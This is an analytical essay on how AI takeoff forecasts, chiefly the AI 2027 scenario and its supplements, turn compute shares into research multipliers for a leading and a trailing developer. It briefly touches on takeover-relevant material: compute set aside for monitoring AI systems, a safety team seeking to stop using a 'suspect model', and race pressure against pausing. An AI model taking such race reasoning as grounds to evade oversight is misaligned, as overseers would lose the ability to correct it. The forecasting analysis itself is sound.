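# How forecasts of AI takeoff derive the research speed of leading and trailing developers from their compute

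## What a progress multiplier measures and how compute enters it

AI takeoff is the period in which AI systems go from matching human experts at some kinds of work to far exceeding them at nearly all of it. Forecasts of its length depend largely on a feedback loop in which companies use AI systems to do AI research, and the research produces better systems that do the next round faster. Computing power ("compute") limits this loop because AI systems need chips both to run and to test their ideas. A developer with fewer chips should therefore progress more slowly, and several forecasts try to estimate how much more slowly.

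The best known of these forecasts is AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published in April 2025 with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander. It follows two fictional companies, the American OpenBrain and its Chinese rival DeepCent, month by month through 2027. OpenBrain is the leader, meaning the developer with the most capable AI, and DeepCent is a follower. Kokotajlo and Lifland work at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit. Two other groups have built or informed the competing models. Forethought is a research organisation where Tom Davidson studies how AI might accelerate its own development, and Epoch AI is an institute that tracks the world's AI chips and models the economics of automation.

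### The test behind the multiplier

In the scenario's early 2026, OpenBrain makes as much algorithmic progress in one week with AI assistants as it would in 1.5 weeks without them, so its progress multiplier is 1.5. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, defines the multiplier generally by comparing the same AI project under two conditions. In the first, the project works as normal, with AI speeding up its research. In the second, it may not use AI for that purpose. It may not add much compute in either condition. If the project needs N weeks under the second condition to make as much progress as it makes in one week under the first, the multiplier is N.

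Although the second condition bans AI, researchers there may still use AI systems in a "static role", for example to generate synthetic training data or as the subjects of experiments, since AI research would otherwise be impossible. They may not let AI choose, design or carry out the experiments. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which replaced the forecasting models behind the scenario, keeps the progress multiplier but renames it "AI software R&D uplift".

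The multiplier covers the whole research process, including time spent waiting for experiments to finish, so it can be far smaller than the speed of the AI workers. By March 2027 in the scenario, OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 copies of the best human coder, each working 30 times faster than a person, but its algorithms improve only four times as fast as they would without AI.

A progress multiplier applies only to algorithmic progress, meaning better ways of turning compute into capability. AI systems also improve because developers train and run them on more compute, and AI 2027 estimates that each source accounts for about half of current progress. With a multiplier of M and normal growth in compute, the overall speedup is therefore about (M + 1)/2. This gives 5.5 for M = 10, which the scenario rounds to about 5, and only 1.25 for M = 1.5. The overall speedup would be lower if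 chip supplies grew more slowly than usual.

A multiplier also does not determine how far progress will go. AI 2027 supposes that the cost of training a model as good as GPT-4 halves every year under ordinary human research. A multiplier of 100 would bring a halving every 3.65 days, but perhaps only five to ten halvings would remain before researchers hit diminishing returns and physical limits, so these gains would end within weeks. The AI Futures Project's own earlier timelines model implicitly and wrongly assumed that a constant twofold multiplier would double the growth rate of software efficiency forever. Correcting that assumption, together with lower estimates of how much early AI systems help, made the group's median date for a superhuman coder about two years later.

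### Two uses for the same chips

Forecasters count chips in H100-equivalents (H100e), after the Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. One million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, therefore count as about 2.3 million H100e. A developer's compute share is the part of the world total that it can use, whether it owns the chips or rents them, as Anthropic and OpenAI mostly do.

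Developers use chips to run AI models that do research. A trained model is a file of numbers called weights, which takes up about three terabytes for one of OpenBrain's models in AI 2027. Whoever holds the weights can run as many copies of the model as their chips allow. The copies that do research make up the developer's automated research labor. A developer can run many slow copies or fewer fast ones, but running them faster reduces their total output. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, calculated both extremes for a very large model on 1,000 of the specialised chips he expects a leading company to have in 2027. Those chips could run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens (fragments of words) per second each, or 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens per second each. The fast copies are 30 times quicker, but together they produce less than a tenth as much text.

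Chips also run the experiments. Researchers mostly test a new training method by training a small model with it, then repeating the test at larger scale. How much they learn per chip depends on research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run and drawing the right conclusions from them. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's accounting, a researcher with ten times better taste needs a tenth of the experiment compute for the same algorithmic progress.

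Dean projects how a leading company would divide its chips as research becomes automated:

| Use of the leader's chips | 2024 | Early 2027 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| Generating training data | 20% | 27% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 14% | 35% |
| Running AI researchers | 1% | 6% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 20% | 13% |
| Monitoring AI systems | 2% | 3% | 4% |
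| Average total (H100e) | 250,000 | 7 million | 15 million |

He calls these shares a best guess rather than an informed forecast, and they depend on the scenario's own pace of automation. The share for running AI researchers stops at 6% because the company would by then have plenty of research labor, and running more copies would take chips from experiments, which are already short of compute. Experiment compute grows about 500-fold, from some 10,000 H100e to more than 5 million.

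Training runs also affect research, though less directly. A bigger run produces a more capable model, which is better at research.

A single H100e figure can mislead when it covers both uses, because it measures only raw processing speed, and the speed of a running model also depends heavily on how fast a chip can read its memory. Dean therefore switches to a unit based on memory bandwidth when he counts AI researchers, and Epoch AI published an index in November 2026 that compares chips on memory and inter-chip communication as well as processing speed. A follower with older or unusual chips may be further behind in one use than in the other.

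The three groups disagree about what happens when research labor multiplies but experiment compute does not. The AI Futures Project thinks the answer depends mainly on whether AI systems gain research taste faster than new ideas become harder to find. Davidson, at Forethought, relies more on past efficiency gains. The estimate that Kokotajlo and Lifland cite implies that those gains are just large enough for progress on fixed hardware to sustain itself. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, writing for Epoch AI, argued that research depends so much on experiments and data that any acceleration from added research labor would probably fade early, if it started.

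### Why a multiplier is not a speed

On the plain definition, a multiplier compares a developer with itself. Its research pace, the absolute speed at which its algorithms improve, is its multiplier times the pace it would have without AI. For two developers this gives an identity:

leader's pace ÷ follower's pace = (leader's multiplier ÷ follower's multiplier) × (leader's pace without AI ÷ follower's pace without AI)

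Suppose the leader's extra chips and staff would make it 1.5 times as fast as the follower if neither used AI. If both have a multiplier of 10, the leader is also 1.5 times as fast with AI. If the follower's multiplier were 8 instead, the leader would be 10/8 × 1.5, or about 1.9, times as fast. Calculating the ratio of their speeds therefore requires their relative speed without AI as well as their multipliers.

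Depending on the model, compute can affect either the progress multiplier or the pace without AI. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, raises labor and compute each to a fixed power and multiplies the results. Compute then scales progress with and without AI by the same factor, so it cancels out of the multiplier, which is the ratio of the two. METR models a single course of development, so comparing two developers requires running the model twice. If they had the same staff and software and had automated the same fraction of research tasks, their multipliers would be identical even if their chips were unequal, and the chip gap would matter only through their paces without AI. In practice, the developer with less compute would probably also have a lower multiplier, because in METR's model the automated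 fraction rises with compute times software efficiency.

Kokotajlo and Lifland qualify the self-comparison in an appendix. For every company, the condition without AI uses OpenBrain's researchers and compute, projected forward from historical growth, and only the AI systems are the company's own. By this definition, DeepCent's multiplier is the speedup that DeepCent's AI would give a lab of OpenBrain's size.

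They chose a common baseline because a company's own baseline could change its multiplier even when its AI had not changed. Once AI does most of the research, a company that dismissed its obsolete staff would slow its hypothetical no-AI research almost to a halt, and its multiplier would shoot up. An influx of chips would also distort the multiplier, because AI systems make better use of abundant compute than people do. They call the common baseline the least bad solution they found. It makes the multiplier close to a property of the AI system, but a follower's multiplier then leaves out its own shortage of chips, so anyone comparing rivals has to account for that shortage separately to get the follower's real pace.

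The choice of baseline affects how one reads the scenario's figures for August 2027. OpenBrain then has a multiplier of 25 and 20% of the world's compute, while DeepCent has a multiplier of 10 and 10% of the compute. DeepCent moves at half OpenBrain's pace, "mainly due to the compute deficit". On the self-comparison, a pace ratio of 2 and a multiplier ratio of 2.5 imply that OpenBrain without AI would run at 0.8 times the pace of DeepCent without AI, despite having twice the chips, which is hard to reconcile with the stated cause. On the common baseline, DeepCent would reach 40% of OpenBrain's pace if it had OpenBrain's resources, and with fewer chips it should fall below that, yet the scenario puts it at 50%. The numbers are round, and the gap between 40% and 50% is small beside the uncertainty in any of them, but they are too imprecise for anyone to infer the effect of compute from them.

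### What "two months ahead" can mean

Strictly, a lead is the time the follower needs to reach the leader's present capability. People also use the word for the difference in capability on a given date and for the difference in research pace. In the scenario's August 2027, DeepCent trails in all three senses. It is two months behind, its AI systems speed up research less, and it advances at half the leader's pace.

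A follower's lag in months can mean the time since the leader was where the follower is now, or the time until the follower reaches the leader's current position. The two measures agree only if both developers cross the gap at the same speed. If the leader has moved at a steady pace and the follower goes half as fast, a follower that is two months behind by the first measure needs four months to reach the leader's current position.

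A developer with a short lead in time can have a large lead in capability. OpenBrain's multiplier rises from 10 in June 2027 to 25 in August, so in those two months it makes as much algorithmic progress as it would have made in 20 to 50 months without AI. The capability gap can also grow while the time lead stays the same. If a follower retraced the leader's accelerating path exactly two months later, the amount of progress separating them would increase every month.

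Which quantity matters depends on the decision. In the scenario, when OpenBrain's safety team asks the company to stop using a suspect model, the objection is that DeepCent is just two months behind. The forward-looking time matters here because it limits how long the leader can pause without being overtaken. Defense officials worry about whether a six-month lead in AI could leave an opponent defenseless against cyberattack, which depends on how much AI capability improves in those six months. The difference in pace determines whether the gap in time or capability widens or closes. DeepCent moves at half the leader's speed and faces new export controls on chips, so it is more likely to fall further behind. Its government therefore considers another attempt at theft and an attack on Taiwan, where most American AI chips are made.

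## How the AI 2027 authors set the leader's multipliers

OpenBrain's multiplier rises from 1.5 in early 2026 to 50 in September 2027. Kokotajlo and Lifland explain the rise by estimating the multiplier at four AI capability milestones and assuming that it grows exponentially between them.

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Multiplier | Human-only years to the next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Any coding task in AI research, as well as the company's best coder | 5 | 4 (15% chance of 0) |
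| Superhuman AI researcher | The whole job of the best human AI researcher | 25 | 19 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Exceeds the best human researcher by twice the margin by which the best exceeds the company's median researcher | 250 | 95 |
| Artificial superintelligence | Exceeds the best professionals by a similar margin at every cognitive task | 2,000 | none |

The first three milestones also require that the company can use 5% of its compute to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human researchers, with each agent finishing tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best person.

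The last column gives the years that people would need to reach the next milestone without AI and with a fixed stock of chips. The multipliers shorten those times. In the authors' simulations, the four years after the superhuman coder take a median of about four months, the next 19 years take another four months, and the final 95 years take two. If a superhuman coder existed in March 2027, the median date for superintelligence would be April 2028, with an 80% interval from June 2027 to beyond 2100. Halving every multiplier would double the length of every step, so the forecast's speed depends heavily on these four numbers. The authors chose them largely by judgment, as they acknowledged in a disclaimer added in December 2025.

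### What free coding is worth

Kokotajlo and Lifland split AI research into selecting experiments and implementing them. Selection means having ideas, ranking them and interpreting results. Implementation means writing the code, then running and monitoring the experiment. A superhuman coder takes over implementation, while human scientists continue to select experiments.

The authors guess that coding would become about 100 times as fast, because the AI coders are quicker than people, more numerous, and all as good as the best human. Research as a whole would speed up far less, because running experiments and deciding what to try next would still take time. To estimate the overall effect, the authors list ways in which almost free coding would get more research out of the same chips:

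| Effect of a superhuman coder | Change in research speed |
|---|---|
| Concentrating chips on the most urgent project | 1.5 to 3 times |
| Running smaller experiments | 1.2 to 2 times |
| Wasting less compute | 1.2 to 2 times |
| Running more elaborate experiments | 1.1 to 1.5 times |
| Blind spots that identical copies share | 0.8 to 1 times |

The largest gain comes from giving a company's best team more of its chips. Today, a company that gave that team all of its compute instead of a fifth would speed the team up by perhaps 1.5 times, because the chips would stand idle or do unimportant work while the team wrote code. With a superhuman coder, the team could launch each experiment soon after the last one finished, so five times the chips would make the team about five times as fast. A superhuman coder would also reduce waste by checking every experiment for bugs before it starts, watching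 it run, and stopping it once the result is clear. At frontier companies, even medium-sized experiments often run overnight with nobody watching.

Multiplying the ranges gives a speedup of 5.8, with a 90% interval from 3.4 to 10. The authors lowered this to 5 because they suspected bottlenecks they had not noticed, and because the same method gave an implausibly high number for the next milestone. They also thought the list might be too short, which would make the speedup larger, since the coder would help somewhat with selecting experiments and could build better training environments. They call the 5 "just a guess".

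### Three estimates for the superhuman AI researcher

A superhuman AI researcher also automates selection. When the authors extended their list to cover this, they got a multiplier of 417 (90% interval 130 to 1,900). The extended list starts from the coder's multiplier and adds further rounds of the same savings. It also adds gains in research taste, with a factor of 2 to 8 for having many more minds work on each decision and 1.5 to 5 for using better ones. Shared blind spots could reduce the total by up to 70%. Kokotajlo and Lifland set the result aside because it felt too high and because two methods they considered more reliable gave 26 and 24.

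The method that gave 26 starts from a hypothetical in which digital copies replace the company's researchers one for one, equally skilled but 30 times as fast. The company has the same chips, so it can do only a thirtieth as much computation as before for each hour of research work. The speedup therefore depends on how much research suffers from having less compute per hour of work.

The AI 2027 authors used informal polls to estimate how compute affects research speed. In a Twitter poll with 185 responses, the median respondent expected ten times the compute to make their research between 1.2 and 2 times as fast. Six AI safety researchers answered the same question on Slack, and their median answer was 1.18 times as fast. With a tenth of their compute, they expected to work at a median of 0.6 times their present speed, with answers from 0.2 to 1. The authors lowered the 0.6 to 0.4 because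 they thought frontier AI research depends more on compute than the respondents' work does.

If a tenfold cut in compute slows research to 40% of normal speed, research speed varies with compute raised to the power 0.4. A 30-fold cut then leaves about 26% of normal speed, and copies working 30 times as fast would make about 7.7 times as much progress. Kokotajlo and Lifland mistakenly calculate 22% from the same formula, which gives a speedup of 6.6, rounded to 7. This error matters much less than their earlier adjustment of the poll's figure from 60% to 40%. Keeping 60% would have given a speedup of about 14, and using the lowest answer in the poll, 20%, would have given about 3.

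The two authors also disagreed about how to account for sleep. AI systems work around the clock, so copies that are 30 times as fast as a person who is working do 60 to 100 times as much in a day. Lifland would therefore have raised the 7 to about 10. Kokotajlo kept it at 7, partly because the polls had asked about a tenfold cut in compute and he did not want to extrapolate too far from the answers.

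The next steps turn the copies into superhuman AI researchers:

- **Numbers.** There are 30 times as many AI workers as there were researchers. The authors estimate that this adds a factor of 3 (90% interval 1.5 to 6), so output rises with roughly the cube root of the workforce. The extra workers can design each experiment more carefully, monitor it and debate its meaning. They can also pursue work that needs little compute, such as theory.
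- **Quality.** Every AI researcher is as good as the best human. Between November 2024 and March 2025 the authors asked eight friends, all current or former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, how much faster research would go if everyone at their company matched its best researcher instead of its median one. The median answer was 6.25, against the authors' own prior guess of 4. A real staff already lies somewhere between those two cases, so they counted half of the gain on a logarithmic scale, which is a factor of 2.5.
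- **Diversity.** The AI researchers are mostly copies of one another and may share weaknesses that a mixed human staff would catch. The authors "wildly guess" that this multiplies progress by somewhere between a quarter and 0.95.

Multiplying 7, 3 and 2.5 gives about 52, and the discount for lost diversity halves it to 26. The 90% interval runs from 8 to 139.

The method that gave 24 starts from a more direct question. In March 2024, five current or former employees of frontier AI companies answered a survey for another research report. They imagined having 30 AI copies of each colleague, each working 30 times as fast, while compute kept growing at its usual rate. They expected overall AI progress to become 1.5 to 20 times as fast, with their estimates averaging about 5 on a logarithmic scale. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled this average to convert it from overall to algorithmic progress. They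 then multiplied by the same 2.5, because the respondents had imagined copies of all their colleagues, not only the best. The 90% interval is 5 to 112.

The authors were surprised that the two methods agreed, and they settled on 25. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both methods take the factor of 2.5 from the same eight people, and an error in that factor would move both answers together. Without it, both methods would still give about 10.

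The survey of five also casts doubt on multiplying separate factors. When its respondents estimated the gains from debugging, better prioritisation, smaller experiments and so on one at a time, the products of their answers averaged 14, nearly three times the 5 they gave when estimating the total directly. Many of these gains overlap. For instance, stopping an experiment early both reduces waste and makes the experiment smaller. Multiplying probably explains part of the implausible 417, and the authors also obtained the coder's 5.8 by multiplying. Shrinking 5.8 in the same proportion on a logarithmic scale would give about 3.

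### Beyond the best human researcher

For the last two milestones, the authors extrapolate from differences between people. Their eight respondents put the gap between a company of top researchers and a company of median ones at a factor of 3.25 for research taste alone. A superintelligent AI researcher is by definition two such gaps above the best human. Squaring 3.25 gives about 10, which raises the multiplier from 25 to 250. The authors use the figure for taste rather than the full 6.25 because they expect engineering skill to matter less once engineers are abundant and experiments are scarce.

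AI 2027 treats superintelligence as a further 1.25 jumps of that size. A little less than one jump takes the AI from surpassing the best researchers in one company to surpassing the best in the whole field, and about half a jump extends its abilities to every other cognitive task. This would raise the multiplier almost 18-fold. AI 2027 cuts the increase to eightfold to allow for expected diminishing returns to research effort as AI nears its limits, which brings the multiplier to 2,000. The half jump for other tasks may not speed up AI research. Without it, the increase would be about sixfold, not far from the eightfold that AI 2027 uses.

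Both steps assume that taste can keep improving well beyond the best people. Kokotajlo and Lifland think that an AI at the limits of intelligence could choose experiments well enough to get at least 1,000 times as much from them as the best human can. They argue that taste varies widely even among the staff of leading companies, with no sign of levelling off at the top, and that the best human researcher is unlikely to be exactly at the limit of what is possible. These are reasons to expect some room for improvement above the human range, but not any particular amount. The evidence for 250 and 2,000 is eight people's impressions of their colleagues, extrapolated to systems that nobody has observed.

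The scenario's multiplier rises past 2,000 to reach 1,000,000 by 2035, although the authors say they put little effort into that figure and that the story would be much the same if the multiplier levelled off at 1,000. Such large multipliers are hard to interpret as comparisons with human research, since AI systems would eventually make discoveries that people alone would never make.

### The same rise in three versions

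The AI 2027 project published its multipliers in three places, and they do not match exactly. The takeoff supplement gives a number for each milestone. Dean's compute supplement gives an average for each quarter of 2027, alongside the leading company's chips. The scenario gives figures for particular months. For the scenario's last quarter, the table uses the figure quoted in Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days*, a blog analysis of the forecast.

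| 2027 | Kokotajlo and Lifland, by milestone | Dean, quarterly average | AI 2027 scenario | Leader's compute (H100e) | Of which experiments (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | Coder: 5 | 4 | January 3, March 4 | 7 million | 1.0 million |
| April to June | | 10 | June 10 | 9 million | 1.9 million |
| July to September | Researcher: 25 | 50 | August 25, September 50 | 12 million | 3.4 million |
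| October to December | Superintelligent researcher: 250; superintelligence: 2,000 | 2,000 | About 2,500 at superintelligence (Second Thoughts) | 15 million | 5.3 million |

Lifland explained the differences in the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. The team finished most of the compute forecast early and carried its numbers into the scenario. The takeoff forecast came later, when changing the pace of the story would have meant a lot of rewriting. It influenced the spacing of the milestones but otherwise mainly explains the authors' reasoning. The scenario's multipliers are therefore judgments supported by the supplement rather than calculated from it.

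Some of the variation reflects progress between milestones. Dean lists the leader's AI as a superhuman coder in both of the first two quarters, but the multiplier rises from 4 to 10 because the AI is also gaining some ability to select experiments. Even in June, OpenBrain's research would slow by half without its remaining human researchers.

All three versions imply that compute contributes little to the rise. Between the first quarter and the last, the leader's total compute about doubles, its experiment compute grows fivefold, and its multiplier grows 500-fold. If research speed varies with compute to the power 0.4, as the authors assumed after the polls, five times the experiment compute would only double research speed. The number and speed of AI researchers don't explain the increase either. Dean has 300,000 copies running at 230 tokens per second in the first quarter and 600,000 running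 at 430 in the last, so their total output grows less than fourfold. Counting both effects in full would still leave a factor of about 60, which has to come from AI systems becoming better researchers. In the takeoff supplement, the multiplier reaches 2,000 even though compute does not grow.

Compute limits how much of the extra labor turns into progress. In the step-by-step estimate for the superhuman AI researcher, 30 times as many workers going 30 times as fast do 900 times the labor, but they speed up research only 21-fold before the adjustments for quality and diversity. In the scenario's September, 300,000 copies of OpenBrain's newest system, each better at research than any person, think at about 50 times human speed. Algorithmic progress is also about 50 times as fast as it would be without AI, so the number and skill of the copies seem to add nothing beyond their speed. In the scenario,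 this is because of a shortage of compute for experiments. A company with more chips would make more progress with the same AI workforce, but for a given amount of compute the multiplier depends on how good the AI is, so DeepCent's older systems give it a lower one.

### Amdahl's law

Critics of the forecast have argued that such large multipliers are impossible because AI cannot speed up every part of research. They cite Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that the steps that do not get faster limit the speed of the whole process. If researchers spend 10% of their time on a task that AI cannot accelerate, such as gathering data from people, research can never go more than ten times as fast, however quickly AI does the rest. On this reasoning, a multiplier of 25 would require AI to eliminate 96% of the time research now takes, and a multiplier of 2,000 would require it to eliminate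 99.95%.

Second Thoughts applies the point to the superhuman coder. Engineers spend much of their time on things other than writing code, so automating 80% of their work would require far more general systems than those of 2025. Even that would produce much less than a fivefold speedup, because progress also depends on compute and data, which coding does not supply. To reach fivefold, AI would have to automate much more than 80% of the work or improve research in another way, such as choosing better experiments than the experts do.

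Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that the time spent on today's tasks does not limit progress, because AI can change what the research consists of. They imagine an AI that is far better than people at choosing experiments but worse at carrying them out. Research could more than double in speed even if implementation took half of the researchers' time and got no faster, because each experiment would be worth more. If the AI picked experiments ten times as valuable, progress would be ten times as fast regardless of the rest of the process. They also expect synthetic data to replace much of the data that comes from people.

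The reply is sound as far as it goes, since Amdahl's law assumes that the work stays the same and only its speed changes. But it does little to support the multiplier for the superhuman coder, which by definition does not choose the experiments. That multiplier of 5 depends on the claim that a company with unlimited coding would reorganise its research to get about five times as much from each chip. This claim also avoids Amdahl's law, but it has less support than the argument about taste. For the superhuman AI researcher, the objection becomes mostly one about compute. This system matches the best person at every cognitive part of the job and is 30 times as fast, so only the steps that aren't cognitive stay slow, above all running experiments. The step-by-step estimate accounts for this by treating compute as 30 times scarcer.

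The multipliers of 250 and 2,000 depend almost entirely on research taste. The blog Second Thoughts gives an example of how a 2,500-fold speedup could arise. AI systems might choose experiments ten times as well as people do, learn five times as much from each one, prevent the bugs that had ruined half of them, and use 1/25 as much compute per experiment. The blog calls any one of these a remarkable achievement.

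It also identifies a kind of slow step that better research taste may not remove, because some flaws appear only when people use a system. For example, Waymo, Google's self-driving car company, rented a parking lot next to apartment buildings in San Francisco, and its idle cars began honking at one another at night, which its developers had evidently not foreseen. If AI systems need such experience to become superhuman at business or biology, research inside a company's data centers cannot proceed at 2,000 times its normal speed for long. The forecast assumes that simulated environments can replace most of this experience.

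### The early multipliers and the evidence from 2026

The early multipliers are the easiest to test, because AI 2027 considers its forecast much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than after it. The scenario's multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026. By January 2027, it is 2 for the latest version of the same system and 3 for its successor. If the content of research stayed the same, these multipliers would require AI to cut research time by a third, a half and two thirds, respectively.

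To measure its own multiplier, a developer would have to run two comparable research groups and bar one of them from using AI. A company in a race has little reason to do that, so the evidence about 2026 is indirect. AI systems clearly improved at coding. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP and worked at METR when he interviewed Lifland in 2026, said that the best system could by then complete coding tasks that take people about 14 hours, with a 50% chance of success. Lifland roughly recalled that the figure had been two hours a year earlier. These figures do not measure how much of a research project consists of such tasks, so they cannot be converted into a multiplier. The share of a company's code that AI writes cannot be converted into one either, since a company can automate most of its coding and still spend most of its time on experiments.

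The AI Futures Project later lowered its estimates of how much early AI systems speed up research, which suggests that the multiplier of 1.5 for early 2026 was too high. A smaller speedup then would delay the superhuman coder, but it would not directly change that coder's estimated multiplier of 5, which is tied to a level of ability rather than a date. The 5 would be more doubtful if AI came to write nearly all of a company's code and research still sped up only slightly, because the 5 assumes that a company can use its chips much better when coding takes almost no effort.

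## How AI 2027 turns chip shares into a slower Chinese project

In August 2027, DeepCent advances at half OpenBrain's pace, which AI 2027 attributes mainly to a shortage of chips. The chip numbers come from a fairly detailed forecast of production and purchases, but neither the scenario, including its endings and footnotes, nor its supplements contain a formula for converting a compute share into a pace or a progress multiplier. The authors chose DeepCent's pace and multiplier by judgment. One can still calculate how strongly research speed would have to depend on compute to produce those numbers, and compare the result with the authors' other estimates.

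### The world's chips and the leader's share

Dean begins with the world's total stock of AI chips, counting any chip that is at least about a quarter as efficient as an H100. He estimates that this stock was 8.5 million H100 equivalents (H100e) at the end of 2024. He expects it to grow by a factor of about 2.25 a year, reaching 18 million at the end of 2025, 40 million at the end of 2026 and 100 million at the end of 2027.

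This growth is the product of two trends. Each year, chips of a given size become about 1.35 times as powerful, and manufacturers make about 1.65 times as many. Dean expects production to depend on two specialised steps, making fast memory and packaging it together with the processors. Silicon wafers should not run short before 2028. In 2023, TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most AI chips, used at most 3% of its most advanced production lines for them.

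Leading AI companies take a growing share of this stock. Dean's example of a leader is OpenAI, which had about 460,000 H100e at the end of 2024, or 5% of the world total. He expects the leading company to have 15% to 20% by the end of 2027. Its compute grows about 40-fold, because the world's stock grows about tenfold and the company's share about fourfold. Dean attributes the rising share to revenue, which he projects will climb from $4 billion in 2024 to $140 billion in 2027 for the leader. He expects cloud companies such as Microsoft to build data centers to meet the demand, while smaller buyers' shares shrink. He considers this one of the more uncertain parts of the forecast, and says the figures could describe any of the top three companies.

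In the scenario, OpenBrain has 20% of the world's compute in August 2027, slightly more than the 16% to 18% that Dean gives the leader around that time. All US companies together have 70%, but they compete with one another, so DeepCent's research pace relative to OpenBrain's depends on OpenBrain's share rather than the US total. The other companies' compute would matter if the US government pooled it. That month, the White House draws up a plan to seize the trailing companies' data centers for OpenBrain, which would raise its share to 50%.

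### China's chips

Dean estimates China's share of the world's AI compute from who owns the chips. At the end of 2024, ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu owned about 9%, and owners outside China and the United States held another 9%. Dean counts half of that second 9% as Chinese, because much of it is in Malaysia and Singapore, and he thinks Chinese companies probably use those chips there or smuggle them home. This brings China's share to about 14%.

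Dean expects China's share to stay roughly constant through 2027, although he puts it at 12% in his summary and 13% in his detailed projection. China would keep up with a fast-growing world total by making more of its own chips, about three years behind Nvidia's in quality, and by getting around poorly enforced export controls. The method that gave 14% for 2024 gives only 10.5% for the end of 2027, when the four companies own 8% and the rest of the world 5%. The other two or three points would have to come from chips smuggled to other Chinese firms. Dean mentions these chips but doesn't give a number for them.

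AI 2027 puts China at about 12% of the world's AI compute in mid-2026, or 3 million H100e. It had half as much a year earlier. The authors break down the 1.5 million H100e that China gained in between:

| Source of new chips | Number of chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggled Nvidia GB300s | 60,000 | 450,000 |
| Huawei 910Cs, made in China | 2 million | 800,000 |
| Legal imports, such as Nvidia's H20 | 1 million | 250,000 |

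Domestic production provides more than half of the growth in China's compute, and smuggling provides nearly a third from very few chips. The two sources other than smuggling supply about 3 million chips, equal to 1.05 million H100s. An American company could match that rated performance with about 420,000 of Nvidia's B200s, the standard chip of 2025 and 2026, each worth about 2.5 H100s. China has to connect and maintain about seven times as many chips.

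In the scenario, China has 10% of world compute by August 2027, two or three percentage points below Dean's projection for the end of that year. The gap between the two projects depends at least as much on how many of those chips DeepCent can use as on China's total.

### Putting a country's chips into one project

Dean estimates that only 20% of China's compute went to developing advanced AI in 2024, which amounts to 3% of the world total. Elsewhere in the supplement, he gives the starting point as 2% of the world total and 40% of China's compute. Those two figures are inconsistent, because 40% of China's compute would be about 5% of the world total. He expects the share of China's compute used for advanced AI to reach 90% by the end of 2027, which would be 12% of the world total. Nearly all of that increase comes from moving chips from other uses to AI development.

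In AI 2027's scenario, China's leader begins to nationalise AI research in mid-2026, and the best researchers gradually join a collective under DeepCent. At first, companies share only ideas, since their chips are busy with existing work. By the end of the year they share model weights and divide tasks among their data centers, so one might train a new model while another generates training data and a third runs experiments. The government also starts building a huge data center for DeepCent at the Tianwan nuclear power plant, in what it calls a Centralized Development Zone.

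In AI 2027, the collective uses almost half of China's AI compute in mid-2026. The rest runs services such as social media recommendations, or sits in clusters too small and scattered to be useful. At least 80% of new chips go to the zone, and the others go to companies that had already placed large orders for other purposes. The zone's share passes 90% by the end of the year and approaches 100% by August 2027. As the new chips arrive, the zone grows from 2 million H100e in February 2027 to 5 million in August.

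The scenario's main text puts almost all of China's compute at DeepCent's disposal by August. A footnote is more precise. The zone holds 60% of the national total, and DeepCent uses another 15% elsewhere for less sensitive work. The remaining quarter is at sites without strong security, which China keeps out of the project for fear of American cyberattacks. DeepCent would then have 7.5% of the world's compute, which makes OpenBrain's advantage larger than the 2:1 of the headline figures:

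| Date and source | China's share of world compute | Part used for advanced AI | Share for advanced AI | Leader's share | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024, Dean | 14% | 20% | 3% | 5% | 1.7 |
| Mid-2026, AI 2027, with Dean's figure for the leader | 12% | almost 50% | 6% | 14% | 2.3 |
| August 2027, AI 2027, main text | 10% | almost all | 10% | 20% | 2.0 |
| August 2027, AI 2027, footnote | 10% | 75% | 7.5% | 20% | 2.7 |
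| End of 2027, Dean | 13% | 90% | 12% | 20% | 1.7 |

The 2024 row compares OpenAI with all of China's AI developers together, so the best single Chinese company was further behind than it suggests.

The absolute numbers give a ratio closer to 2:1. If 5 million H100e is 60% of China's compute, DeepCent's 75% share is about 6.3 million. Dean gives the leader an average of 12 million in that quarter, so the ratio would be 1.9. Two to one is therefore a reasonable middle estimate, but AI 2027's own figures allow anything from 1.7 to 2.7.

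The scenario describes centralisation as China's only advantage, and by these figures it roughly halves the compute gap. If DeepCent still controlled only half of China's chips in August 2027, OpenBrain would have four times as much compute as DeepCent.

### DeepCent's speed, multiplier and lag

DeepCent's multiplier of 10, compared with OpenBrain's 25, seems to follow from DeepCent's two-month lag, since OpenBrain had a multiplier of 10 in June, two months earlier. On AI 2027's common baseline, a developer whose AI is two months out of date should have the multiplier the leader had two months ago. AI 2027 applies the same idea to early 2026, when stealing OpenBrain's best model would speed up Chinese research by nearly 50%, the same boost OpenBrain gets from it.

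The multipliers also fit the difference in pace. DeepCent caught up in February 2027 by stealing Agent-2, which was then tripling OpenBrain's research speed. By August, OpenBrain's multiplier had risen from 3 to 25. Half that rise on a logarithmic scale would have given DeepCent a multiplier of 8.7, close to the scenario's 10. AI 2027 does not present this as its own calculation, but the result shows that about six months at half speed is enough to open up roughly this gap in AI quality.

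The length of a developer's lag depends on more than its chips. DeepCent is six months behind in mid-2026, when OpenBrain has about 2.3 times its compute. A year later the compute gap is about the same, but DeepCent is only two months behind because of the theft. Other American companies have plenty of chips but trail by longer. In July 2027 they release systems that come close to the automated coder OpenBrain had in January. Dean expects Google's AI development to have 16% of the world's compute at the end of 2027, more than the whole Chinese project.

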